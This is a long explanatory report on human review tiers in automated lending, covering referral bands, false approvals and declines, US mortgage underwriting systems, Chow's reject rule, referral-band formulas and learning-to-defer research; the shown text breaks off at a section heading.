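# Human review tiers in automated lending and the cost of wrong decisions

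## What is a tiered credit decision, and how can it go wrong?

In a tiered credit decision, a computer system approves loan applications whose risk is clearly acceptable, declines those whose risk is clearly too high, and passes the rest to an underwriter, a member of staff who judges whether a loan is sound. Passing an undecided application to a person is called a referral, and the range of scores that triggers one is the referral band. The applications that the system decides without a person make up the automatic tier.

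Lenders tier credit decisions because scoring models are fast, cheap and consistent but still make mistakes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, tells its examiners that well-designed models are usually more reliable than subjective judgment, but that no model will ever be perfectly right (*Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter of its manual on credit card lending).

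### From application to notice

Novuna, a British lender that finances purchases through retailers, uses a simple tiered system. According to Novuna's *Introducing Dale Huby*, an interview with one of its underwriters, a customer who applies in a shop or online is automatically approved, automatically rejected or referred for manual assessment. That result depends on several steps, and a mistake at any of them carries forward.

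Suppose the customer wants credit for a new kitchen. The lender first collects their income, job and housing details from the application form, and their borrowing history from a credit bureau. The bureau's file can be misleading. The FDIC gives the example of a bank that does not report a card's credit limit to the bureau. The scoring model may then use the customer's highest past balance in place of the limit, which makes the customer look closer to the limit than they are and lowers their score.

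The lender then applies policy rules, which are fixed conditions that apply whatever the score, such as a minimum age, a matching address or no recent bankruptcy. An applicant who fails one may be declined or referred, depending on the rule. Rules can make the score irrelevant. MeridianLink, an American vendor of lending software, describes a car lender that automatically approved only 2 percent of applications because it had added an overly strict set of rules to a generic credit score. Presumably, many of the applications that reached its underwriters were referred because of a rule, not because anyone doubted the applicant.

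The score ranks applicants by risk. A ranking does not measure how much risk the lender is taking, so the lender converts the score into a default probability, the model's estimate of the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. Calibration is how closely those estimates match the default rates the lender later observes. In the FDIC's example, a bureau's chart shows 1 bad account in 20 at a given score, but the bank finds 5 in 20. The bank is then lending at five times the risk it meant to accept, even if the score ranks applicants well.

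A bank with a single cut-off score gives credit to applicants at or above it and rejects the rest, so it refers no one for human review. Some banks instead have a person review applicants whose scores fall within a set band. A bank that uses two different scores has another kind of gray area, where applicants pass one cut-off and fail the other. The FDIC expects such a bank to track the losses on each combination of scores and adjust the cut-offs, so these unclear cases may become clearer over time.

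The lender largely chooses how many applications fall in the band. For the car lender, MeridianLink tested a new scorecard and a shorter list of rules (7 instead of 19) on three years of past applications. It projected 40 percent automatic approvals, 26 percent automatic declines and 34 percent referrals. Dropping the remaining credit-risk rules too would have reduced referrals to 19 percent. These are a vendor's projections for one client. The projected approval rate also assumes that underwriters would still approve 41 percent of the files they saw, which looks like a weak assumption because the new system would already have decided many of the easy ones.

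If the kitchen buyer falls in the band, an underwriter examines creditworthiness and affordability, and may ask for more information. Without it, the underwriter is mostly rereading what the model has already scored. An override is a human decision that departs from the model's, so settling a case on which the model made no recommendation is not an override. A low-side override approves an applicant below the cut-off, and a high-side override declines one above it. The FDIC accepts that overrides bring in information that the scoring system lacks, but warns that a high volume of them amounts to having no cut-off. Novuna tells its retailers, without giving figures, that a referral does not make a decline more likely and that manual review may result in approval for customers whom the system would otherwise have declined.

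The last step is the notice to the applicant. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, told lenders to give a specific reason for a denial even when it is based on a complex model, according to a U.S. News article that WTOP carried in May 2026. A specific reason can help applicants find errors. For example, a customer whose card limit is missing from their credit bureau file has little chance of discovering this unless the notice mentions card balances.

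### Wrong decisions and wrong routes

To estimate a possible loss, a lender needs both the probability of default and the loss given default, which is the share of the debt that the lender fails to recover after a borrower defaults. On a $10,000 loan with a default probability of 5 percent and a loss given default of 60 percent, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.60 × $10,000, or $300. According to the FDIC, credit scores are good at predicting the probability of default but generally not good at predicting the size of the loss.

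A credit decision can be wrong in two ways. A false approval is a loan to a borrower who then defaults, and a false decline is the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. The table shows an invented lender with 1,000 applications. The lender automatically approves applicants with a default probability below 4 percent, automatically declines those above 10 percent and refers everyone in between to underwriters. Without underwriters, it would use a single cut-off at 7 percent.

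| Default probability | Route | Applications | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | Automatic approval | 600 | 12 | 588 |
| 4% to 7% | Referral | 110 | 6 | 104 |
| 7% to 10% | Referral | 90 | 8 | 82 |
| Above 10% | Automatic decline | 200 | 40 | 160 |

With the single cut-off and no referrals, this lender would make 18 false approvals and 242 false declines. The large number of false declines is expected because applicants in the bottom row have an average default probability of 20 percent, so four in five of them would repay. The lender turns them away because the interest from four good borrowers does not cover the loss on the fifth. A decline that proves false in hindsight may still have been a sound decision given the information the lender had. The same is true of a false approval where the borrower later lost a job.

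Routing can also go wrong, through needless and missed referrals. A needless referral is a case that goes to a person although the model would have decided it correctly. Of the 200 referrals, 112 were needless: the 104 good payers whom the 7 percent cut-off would have approved and the 8 defaulters whom it would have declined. A missed referral is a case that stays in the automatic tier although the model decides it wrongly. There were 172 of these: the 12 defaulters in the top row and the 160 good payers in the bottom row. The model would make 260 mistakes on its own, and since these 172 never reach an underwriter, even an underwriter who made no mistakes could correct only 88.

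Better underwriters therefore would not reduce the number of missed referrals. A wider review band would, but it would also add needless referrals. Whether widening it is worthwhile depends on what a review costs and what the underwriter can learn from it. A real lender, unlike the invented one, cannot fill in the bottom row because it sees repayment only for the loans it granted. Statisticians call this gap selective labels. Lenders usually guess at the missing outcomes because, as the FDIC observes, lending to people they would otherwise reject just to improve a model would cost too much.

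### Four points at which a person can enter

Referring an application to a human reviewer before the decision can prevent a bad loan or save a good applicant from refusal, but only if the application falls inside the referral band.

Some lenders could have a second reviewer reread declined applications before the notices go out. This can catch false declines far from any cut-off, such as an applicant whose score collapsed because of a bureau error. It cannot prevent false approvals and may add new ones. In the table, the second reviewer would read 200 files, of which 160 belong to good payers and 40 to defaulters who could be approved by mistake.

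Novuna's underwriting team also handles appeals and complaints from declined customers, which often arrive through the retailer. An appeal gives customers who were declined automatically their first human review, while cases that an underwriter declined after a referral go back to the same team. Appeals reach only the false declines of people who know they can object and take the trouble to do so, which leaves out anyone who simply tries another lender. They also don't catch wrong approvals, because nobody appeals an approval.

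The last check is to sample finished decisions. A reviewer draws files from both the automatic tier and the referred cases and checks how each decision was made. This is usually too late to correct the decision on that loan, but it can reveal approvals that should have been referred, and the lender can then change the rule that let them through. Appeals and second reviews of declines never find these cases. For declined files, the reviewer can check the data and the reasoning, but not whether the applicant would have repaid.

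### The "refer" result in American mortgages

US mortgage lenders have used automated underwriting for more than 30 years. In an unusual arrangement, the lender provides the human reviewer but uses a scoring system supplied by the organization that will carry much of the risk. Fannie Mae runs Desktop Underwriter, and Freddie Mac runs Loan Product Advisor. Both are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against default and has a scorecard called TOTAL. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) covers 24.4 million mortgage decisions in six states from 2019 to 2023. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems evaluated between 77.7 and 90.0 percent of the study's automated decisions each year.

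In all three systems, the unfavorable result is a referral, not a decline. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, "Accept" means the FHA will insure the loan without a manual review, except in certain cases that the lender must downgrade. "Refer" means an FHA-approved underwriter must assess the loan. A lender may not accept or deny an FHA loan on TOTAL's result alone.

After a referral, much of the human work is correcting the data and running the model again. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* (2019), a lender that gets "Refer with Caution" checks the recorded income, assets and debts, checks the credit report, and looks for circumstances outside the data that might explain past trouble. It can then resubmit the file. If the result stands, the lender may underwrite the loan manually, where the loan type allows it. Freddie Mac's system also suggests fixes. In an example from its *Tips for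 Reviewing Caution Mortgages* (2024), adding $25,100 to the down payment might turn a "Caution" into an "Accept". The lender must underwrite by hand only if such fixes fail or none is offered.

The system also has checks after the first result. An older HUD letter describes lenders who, when filing for insurance, entered different figures from those they had scored. Where the new figures were worse, the FHA scored the loan again and sent the file back if "accept" became "refer", which is a direct way to catch a missed referral. Fannie Mae also has lenders review loans after closing, and this quality review includes underwriting decisions and Desktop Underwriter's findings (*Selling Guide*, 2026).

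It is hard to tell how many mortgages are actually decided by a person. According to Fannie Mae's *2025 Annual Housing Activities Report*, "a substantial majority" of the single-family loans it acquires pass through Desktop Underwriter, but a person may still decide a loan that goes through the system. The online lender Better cited a median decision time of two minutes and 24 seconds, WTOP reported, while the mortgage chief of Univest, a regional bank, said that its AI helps to make sense of tax returns and "a human is making the decision."

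Approved loans are better documented. Hoffberg and Reeder, in *The FHA TOTAL Mortgage Algorithm* (2023), examined nearly 5.8 million loans that the FHA had approved through TOTAL since 2004. About 450,000 of them, or 7.8 percent, ended in insurance claims that met the FHA's definition of a bad outcome. The lowest-scoring tenth of loans held 16 percent of the bad outcomes under the scorecard's first version, 30 percent under the second and 25 percent under the third. Referring that whole tenth to underwriters would therefore have sent them at most 30 percent of the bad loans. FHA data alone were not enough to run the same check on applicants who did not get approval, because most of them never took out an FHA loan.

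The FHA has moved its referral band three times, each time by policy. In 2013 it began to require manual underwriting for borrowers with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43 percent of income. Those files no longer qualified for the lighter paperwork that came with an "Accept", and HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013) required the underwriter to record and document any compensating factor used to justify exceeding the normal ratios. The FHA dropped the rule in August 2016. Having concluded that it was, in this report's terms, missing referrals, it changed TOTAL in March 2019 to send more risky files to people again, without announcing thresholds. The FHA (2019) argued that dropping the rule had contributed to a significant increase in high-risk loans. More than 13 percent of new loans at the end of 2018 went to borrowers with scores below 620, and the average score had fallen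 to 670, the lowest since 2008.

Fannie Mae removed its minimum credit score of 620 for new files from November 16, 2025, and now relies on Desktop Underwriter's assessment of risk, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*.

The effect of the FHA's change is less clear than the reason for it. HUD's *Financial Status of the FHA Mutual Mortgage Insurance Fund FY 2025* tracks loans that combine a credit score below 640, a loan above 95 percent of the home's value and debt payments above 40 percent of income. Their share fell from 11.6 percent of loans made in 2019 to 8.4 percent in 2025. They remain much riskier, with borrowers missing at least three of the first six payments on 3.52 percent of those made in 2025, against 1.15 percent of other loans. The share may have fallen because underwriters turned down the worst of these applicants, but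 average scores also rose over the period, to 679, so the mix of applicants may have changed.

A referral to manual underwriting can have the effect of a decline, even though no underwriter has judged the application, because manual underwriting takes more work and a lender can decide that a file is not worth it. Within two weeks of the 2019 change, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA’s Revised Policy* (2019) reported analysts' view that many of the flagged loans would probably never get FHA insurance, and HousingWire's *Latest FHA shift to mitigate risks may shut out some homebuyers* reported that lenders were worried such loans would not close.

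## When is it worth sending an application to a person?

Referring applications to a reviewer costs money and takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewer improves enough decisions to cover the cost. A lender can estimate this before anyone opens the file, using the probability of default, the money at stake, the price of a review and roughly how often its reviewers are wrong.

### Chow's rule

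The usual starting point is C. K. Chow's pattern recognition paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It describes a system that may leave an item unclassified when the classification is uncertain. Engineers call this "rejecting" the item, but in lending a rejected applicant is someone who gets no loan, so "abstaining" is clearer.

Under Chow's rule, a system abstains when the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of abstaining. Suppose a bank's machine reads the amounts on checks. A misread amount costs $50 on average, and a clerk costs $1 per check. The machine should pass a check to the clerk when its best reading is more than 2 percent likely to be wrong, because 2 percent of $50 is $1. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates the rule with a threshold that depends only on the relative costs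 of error and abstention.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that abstaining has to cost more than a right answer and less than a wrong one. If the clerk were free, the machine would hand over every check it might get wrong, and if the clerk cost more than $50, the machine would hand over none.

Nobody knows the true chance of a mistake, so the system uses an estimate, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* calls "plugging in". A badly calibrated model therefore puts the threshold in the wrong place. The bank in the FDIC's example had five times as many defaults as expected. It would have to refer every applicant with an estimated default probability above 0.6 percent to cover everyone whose true probability was above 3 percent.

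A lender has to change Chow's rule for two reasons. A false approval usually loses much more money than a false decline. Human review is also less reliable in lending, because an underwriter cannot see whether someone will lose their job next year, whereas a clerk can nearly always read a smudged digit.

Let *p* be the default probability, *L* the loss on a default, *G* the profit on a good loan and *c* the cost of a review. Approving the application risks an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and declining it gives up an expected profit of (1 − *p*) × *G*. If the reviewer were never wrong, a referral would cost only *c*, and the lender should refer whenever *c* is smaller than both of those amounts. The band of default probabilities to refer would then run from *c*/*L* to 1 − *c*/*G*.

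On a $10,000 loan with a loss given default of 60 percent, *L* is $6,000. If a good loan earns $900 and a review costs $40, the band runs from a default probability of about 0.7 percent to 95.6 percent, so an underwriter would review nearly every application. This result is absurd because the calculation assumes that the underwriter never makes a mistake.

### The two edges of the band

Real reviewers make both kinds of mistake. Let *a* be the share of future defaulters whom the reviewer approves, and *b* the share of good applicants whom the reviewer declines.

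Start with an application that the model would approve. Sending it to a person has one benefit, which is that the reviewer may catch a defaulter. The chance that the applicant is a future defaulter is *p*, and the reviewer catches a share (1 − *a*) of them, saving *L* each time. Against that, the reviewer turns away a share *b* of the good applicants, losing *G* on each, and the lender pays *c* whatever happens. Referral is better than approval when

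p(1 − a)L > (1 − p)bG + c

Solving for *p* gives the lower edge of the band. The lender should refer instead of approving when

p > (c + bG) / ((1 − a)L + bG)

Now take an application that the model would decline. Declining earns nothing and loses nothing. A reviewer would rescue a share (1 − *b*) of the good applicants, earning *G* on each, but would also let through a share *a* of the defaulters, at a loss of *L* each. Referral is better than refusal when

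(1 − p)(1 − b)G > paL + c

This gives the upper edge. The lender should refer instead of declining when

p < ((1 − b)G − c) / ((1 − b)G + aL)

Without review, the lender would approve any application with an expected profit above zero, so the single cut-off would be G / (G + L), or 13.0 percent in the example.

Both formulas assume for convenience that *a* and *b* are the same at every default probability, but this is probably false. An underwriter who can see the model's score may rely on it, approving more of the defaulters with good scores and declining more of the good applicants with bad ones. That would raise *a* near the band's lower edge and *b* near its upper edge, so the true band would be narrower at both ends than the formulas give.

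Doctors have used the same reasoning since the 1970s to decide when to order a test. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out two thresholds for the probability of disease when a test is imperfect. The doctor should test only if the probability falls between them, treat without testing if it is higher, and do neither if it is lower. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formulas as those above with the fee left out, if default stands for disease and declining the loan stands for treatment.

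Their review also gives a reason to calculate thresholds rather than rely on instinct. The calculated threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis was about a 2 to 3 percent probability of disease, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. A credit manager may have a similar bias, because the accounts show defaults but not the good customers the lender lost.

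Maldonado, Peters and Weber (2020) applied the three-way approach to lending in *Credit scoring using three-way decisions with probabilistic rough sets*. Their method approves or rejects the clear cases in a first step and gathers more information about the others in a second, more expensive step. They tested it on more than 7,000 credit applications from very small businesses in Chile.

### Why the reviewer matters more than the fee

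The table applies the formulas to four reviewers who each charge $40 per file. The last column shows the highest fee at which any referral would be worth making.

| Reviewer | Defaulters approved (a) | Good applicants declined (b) | Referral band | Highest worthwhile fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.7% to 95.6% | $783 |
| Good | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0% to 29.5% | $470 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9.5% to 16.3% | $157 |
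| Useless | 0.6 | 0.4 | None | $0 |

The useless reviewer approves 60 percent of the good applicants and 60 percent of the defaulters. This reviewer catches 40 percent of the defaulters only by rejecting 40 percent of all applicants. The lender could get the same result by tossing a weighted coin, so the review isn't worth any fee.

In general, a reviewer adds information only if *a* + *b* is less than 1. The highest fee worth paying is (1 − a − b) × GL / (G + L). This maximum applies at the cut-off of 13.0 percent, where approving and declining are both worth zero and a second opinion adds the most.

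If a lender declines every referral, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so the sum is also 1. After the FHA's 2019 change, there was concern that lenders would do this.

The fee has little effect on the band. If the good reviewer worked for free, the band would widen only to between 2.1 and 31.0 percent. Doubling the $40 fee would narrow it to between 4.0 and 28.0 percent. The fee would have to rise to about $360 before the good reviewer's band was as narrow as the mediocre reviewer's at $40.

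The reviewer's mistakes cost far more than the reviewer's time. For every defaulter who reaches the reviewer, one extra percentage point on *a* costs $60. For every good applicant, one extra point on *b* costs $9, so a five-point rise in *b* costs $45, which is more than the fee. A lender that saves $15 per file by rushing its underwriters may easily lose money overall.

The fee matters more when the loan is small. Suppose the loan is a tenth as large, so *L* is $600 and *G* is $90, but a review still costs $40. The good reviewer's band shrinks to between 11.4 and 15.7 percent, and the mediocre reviewer is no longer worth using. A lender that makes small loans therefore has a good reason to automate more, even if its model is no better than other lenders' models.

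Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, found a real case in which the band vanishes. They calculated the thresholds for a rapid malaria test that cost €0.71 in rural Burkina Faso. For children under five in the rainy season, the test was worth at most €0.44, so it was not worth using at any probability of malaria. For older patients in the dry season, it was worth up to €0.75, which left a narrow band between 50.6 and 54.7 percent. The actual probability of malaria in that group was 1.7 percent, so the test was not worth using for them either.

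The value of a referral depends on where the application falls within the band. With the good reviewer, a referral gains the lender about $85 at a default probability of 5 percent, $299 at 10 percent and $430 at the cut-off. The gain then falls to $248 at 20 percent and $13 at 29 percent.

Referring applicants with a 5 percent risk of default can be worthwhile, even though 95 in 100 of them would repay and the model would have approved them anyway. In 100 such files, the good reviewer catches 3.5 defaulters on average, which saves $21,000. The reviewer also turns away 9.5 good applicants, which loses $8,550, and the fees come to $4,000, so the lender is $8,450 better off. A sensible referral band therefore includes many applicants whose referral was needless, but only in hindsight.

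Without the review, those 9.5 good applicants among the 100 files would have got their loans. The lender counts each as $900 of lost profit, but the applicant may have lost a car or a business, which *G* does not include. A lender that cared about this harm, or faced a penalty for it, would use a higher figure for the cost of a false decline, which would move the whole band to the right.

### When there are not enough reviewers

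So far we have assumed that the lender can buy as many reviews as it wants at $40 each. Most lenders have a fixed team of reviewers, at least in the short run. When the team has no spare time, referring one applicant means not referring another, so the cost of a review also includes what the lender would have gained from reviewing the other applicant.

Suppose the lender gets ten applications a week for every percentage point of default probability. The good reviewer's band, from 3.0 to 29.5 percent, would produce about 265 referrals a week, but the team can handle only 150. The lender should drop the referrals with the smallest gains, which are those near the edges. It can do this by raising *c* in the formulas until only 150 referrals remain:

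- At c = $40, the band is 3.0% to 29.5%, with 265 referrals.
- At c = $226, the band is 7.4% to 22.4%, with 150 referrals.

The lender still pays $40 per file but should choose which files to review as if each cost $226. The $186 difference is what one more review a week would be worth after paying the $40, so hiring is worthwhile as long as an additional review costs less than $226 in total.

If the lender kept the wide band and its team reviewed the first 150 files to arrive each week, with the model deciding the others, the average review would gain about $215. With the narrow band, it gains about $308. Over 150 files, the difference is roughly $14,000 a week with the same staff and workload.

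Surges in referrals are a separate problem because the backlog can long outlast them. Suppose a team that can review 150 files a week normally receives 140, and a promotion raises that to 200 a week for four weeks. The backlog grows by 50 files a week to 200, at which point a new file waits more than six working days. Once referrals return to 140, the team can reduce the backlog by only ten files a week, so clearing it takes another 20 weeks, five times as long as the surge.

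Each extra referral at the start of this surge makes the queue one file longer for all 24 weeks. If waiting costs the lender $5 per file per week, perhaps because some applicants give up and borrow elsewhere, that referral adds $120 in delay costs. This raises its full cost from $40 to $160, so the band should shrink to between 5.8 and 24.9 percent. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect, since a narrower band would also shorten the queue.

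In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove that this kind of rule is optimal in a mathematical model where a language model can pass questions to human experts. The system should refer a question when the expected cost of the language model's error exceeds the expert's fee plus the expected increase in future costs from a longer queue, so the threshold changes with the backlog. In the simplest version, where the experts finish at most one case per period, the cost of clearing a queue grows roughly with the square of its length.

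Their system also has to estimate how reliable the language model is, but it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews the question. If it overestimates the model's reliability on some type of question, it stops sending those questions to experts and gets no reviews that could correct the error. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system use a pessimistic estimate of the model's reliability until it has enough expert reviews, so it refers more cases at the beginning. They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions. Tracking the queue made no difference when experts kept up with the incoming cases, but it was essential when cases piled up.

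A lender faces the trap mainly with automatic declines, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid, whereas it eventually learns whether its automatic approvals do. When a referral near the upper edge ends in a loan, the lender gets information it could not otherwise get, which might justify a slightly wider band there than the formula gives. The comparison with the model of Saketos and colleagues is not exact, because their experts are always right and answer as soon as they reach the case, while an underwriter's approval may take years to prove right or wrong.

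Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, observe that in the standard theory an algorithm can hand a case to a person at a fixed cost and get the answer immediately. They added queues to that theory for social media platforms, where harmful posts may stay up while they wait for a moderator.

A heavy workload may also make reviewers less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers whose accuracy first rises with practice and then falls as they tire. If underwriters behave like this, a surge raises *a* and *b* as well as *c*, and most of the damage may come from the mistakes. The study used simulated reviewers, so it is unclear how quickly a real underwriter's accuracy would fall.

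### Learning to defer

Under Chow's rule, whether an application goes to a person depends only on how uncertain the model is. But the lender cares whether a person would decide better, and a person may do no better on the applications where the model is uncertain.

The first of two hypothetical applicants is an office worker with a default probability of 13 percent, right at the cut-off. The model has already used everything in the complete file, so a reviewer would do no better than the useless reviewer in the table. The second is a self-employed baker with a default probability of 6 percent. The model handles irregular income badly, but an underwriter can read the baker's tax returns. The underwriter would approve only 20 percent of similar applicants who would default, and would decline 10 percent of those who would repay. Chow's rule would refer the office worker first because the model's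 decision is least certain there. But referring the office worker loses the $40 fee, while referring the baker gains about $163.

Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate, for each case, whether the model or the person is more likely to be right, and send the case to whichever is better. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace the idea to work by David Madras and colleagues in 2018. In that version, one network learns to make the decision and another learns when to hand it over. Training penalizes the system for the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps. On the cases it hands over, training penalizes it for the person's mistakes and adds a fixed penalty for the person's time.

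The method is hard to use in practice. It requires the person's decision on every training case, including thousands of easy ones that no underwriter would normally see. A lender can't substitute its past referrals, because its underwriters saw only the cases that the old system flagged as difficult. Judging whether a reviewer was right also requires a known outcome, so Leitão and colleagues raise selective labels as a further problem, with credit as one of their examples.

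Training the two networks together can also leave the decision model poor at the cases it is likely to hand over, because it isn't penalized for getting them wrong. If half the underwriters are then off sick, the model has to decide cases it never learned to handle. And because the standard method handles each case separately, it would send every file to the best underwriter, no matter how many that person already had.

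### DeCCaF and its simulated analysts

Researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, designed a three-part system to get around several of these problems. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework".

The first is an ordinary classifier, which estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent. It trains on all the available cases, including those that will probably go to a person, so it can still assess those cases when staff are absent.

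The second is a model of human error, which estimates the probability that a given analyst would decide a given case correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision per case, which is what a normal workplace produces. A single model covers the whole team, so data from one analyst can improve its estimates for another who has handled few cases.

The third part assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as one day's alerts. It looks for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions, given how many cases each person can take. The two earlier parts give more weight to expensive mistakes during training, so the assignments reflect cost as well as accuracy.

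Assigning cases as a batch instead of one at a time can make a big difference to the number of correct decisions. Suppose Ann would be right 95 percent of the time on the first case and 90 percent on the second, while Ben would be right 94 percent and 60 percent of the time. Each has time for one case. If the system gives the first case to the best person available, Ann gets it and Ben gets the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. If Ben takes the first case and Ann the second, the expected number is 1.84.

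To test DeCCaF, Alves and colleagues used a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications, generated from real ones. About 1.1 percent were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these among the classifier and nine simulated analysts, with roughly a tenth going to each. A formula generated each analyst's decisions by reversing the correct answer with a probability that depended on the details of the case and the alert model's score.

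The researchers set the alert model to flag either 5 or 15 percent of legitimate applications, and set the cost of a missed fraud at about 3.5, 18 or 88 times that of a wrongful rejection. They ran 25 variations of each of the six combinations. The table shows the average cost of mistakes per 100 alerts, where one missed fraud costs 1. The "rival method", an earlier form of learning to defer, sends each case to the best analyst who still has time.

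| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of missed fraud relative to wrongful rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Rival method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

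Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4 percent. This seems to be the gain over the rival method, since the averages in the table work out at about 9 percent against that method and 13 percent against random assignment. The gain over the classifier alone is larger, at about 25 percent, but much less interesting, because the researchers more or less assumed that people would help. They built each analyst to do better, on average, than rejecting every alert, which was often almost as good as using the classifier.

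The comparison with random assignment is more informative, because it uses the same analysts and changes only who gets which case. The results were uneven. In the top row of the table, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56 percent of the variations, which is too close to half to show a difference. In both settings where a missed fraud was 88 times as costly, the model of human error predicted which decisions the analysts would get right no better than chance. So the benefit depends on whether the system can learn a pattern in the analysts' mistakes, and formulas with a fixed pattern may be easier to learn than people.

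DeCCaF could also distort how a lender judges its staff. The best analyst may get the hardest cases and so end up with the worst record. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data.

The same group had already built a larger test bed, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023). It contains the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts on the same kind of bank account applications, along with limits on how many cases each analyst can take and schedules in which some are absent. Some of the analysts follow the model's score too closely, and others wrongly reject older customers more often. The researchers tested several methods of assigning cases in 300 scenarios.

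FiFAR and the DeCCaF tests used simulated analysts because the researchers could find almost no real data. A suitable dataset has to record many decisions by each identifiable person, and they knew of only two public ones, with 4,374 chest X-rays and 1,471 tweets. A large lender presumably has far more data in its own files, but it would lack the outcomes of the applicants it turned down. In both FiFAR and the DeCCaF tests, the correct answer was known for every case.

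Neither project involved loans. Fraud at account opening is already present when the analyst sees the application, so there is something to find, whereas many defaults result from events that have not happened yet. An underwriter's *a* may therefore have a floor that neither skill nor routing can lower.

### What changes with real people

More recent work questions the assumption that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same regardless of which cases the system sends. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 226 people, but with pictures of galaxies instead of loan applications.

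One study found that learning to defer tends to send people an unusual mix of cases. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3 percent of the training images showed the rarer condition. When the system referred a tenth of all cases, it referred between 38 and 48 percent of the rare ones, depending on the method.

Then they asked each participant to sort 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some people saw an even split, while others saw a set in which 90 percent were of one type. Participants who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62 percent of the smooth ones correctly, against 72 percent for those with an even split. Similarly, participants who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies did worse on the non-smooth ones than the even-split group did. Overall accuracy was also lower with the uneven mixes, at 65 and 66 percent against 75 percent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

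This is the opposite of what happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss the rare item. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected a more even mix, grew suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row, and switched when they shouldn't have. They describe this explanation as exploratory. In the uneven groups, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical answers.

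The galaxy test differs greatly from credit review because its participants were not experts, got no feedback, and had only the picture to judge from. But a referral queue also contains mostly one kind of case. If applicants are spread evenly across the band from 3.0 to 29.5 percent, about five in six of them would repay. If underwriters also grow uneasy after a long run of good files, they would decline more good applicants. An increase in *b* from 0.1 to 0.2, the same ten points as in the galaxy test, would narrow the good reviewer's band to between 5.0 and 27.0 percent.

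It would also make the band harder to set. A lender measures *a* and *b* on the files its underwriters see now and uses them to move the band's edges. Moving the edges changes the mix of files, so the old measurements may no longer hold and the lender would have to measure again after each move. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven, but they did not test whether a warning helps.

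*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a more cautious way to set the tiers. All cases stay with the analysts by default, and the system may take over a range of scores only while recent, randomly chosen audits support it. A lender following this approach would have to justify automating a decision rather than referring it. But loans take months or years to go bad, so audit evidence for a new model would arrive slowly, and the underwriters would have to handle the whole queue in the meantime.

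## How does a lender tell which applications the model is unsure about?

The formulas for the referral band assume the default probability is known. A lender has only the model's estimate, which may be nearly exact for one applicant and far off for another with the same score. The lender needs a way to tell how much to trust the estimate for each application.

Low confidence can mean three things. The application may be a close call, where the lender has plenty of data on similar people and the default probability is near the cut-off. The evidence may be thin, because the applicant has little credit history or is unlike the lender's past borrowers, so the default probability could fall anywhere in a wide range. Or the data may conflict, for example when the application form shows an income of $5,000 a month and the bank statements show deposits of $3,500.

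A reviewer can help most when the data conflict. If two sources give different incomes for an applicant, a payslip or a call to the employer will usually show which is right. A reviewer can also help when evidence is thin, but only by obtaining something the model did not have, such as rent payments or tax returns. When an application is a close call, there is often no further information that would settle it. Of 100 people with a well-established default probability of 13 percent, about 13 will default, and nobody can know which ones on the day they apply.

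Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance aleatoric and uncertainty that comes from too little data epistemic. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, point out that the classic theory of abstaining, which began with Chow, deals only with aleatoric uncertainty. It assumes there is enough training data to eliminate epistemic uncertainty.

### Two applicants at 2 percent

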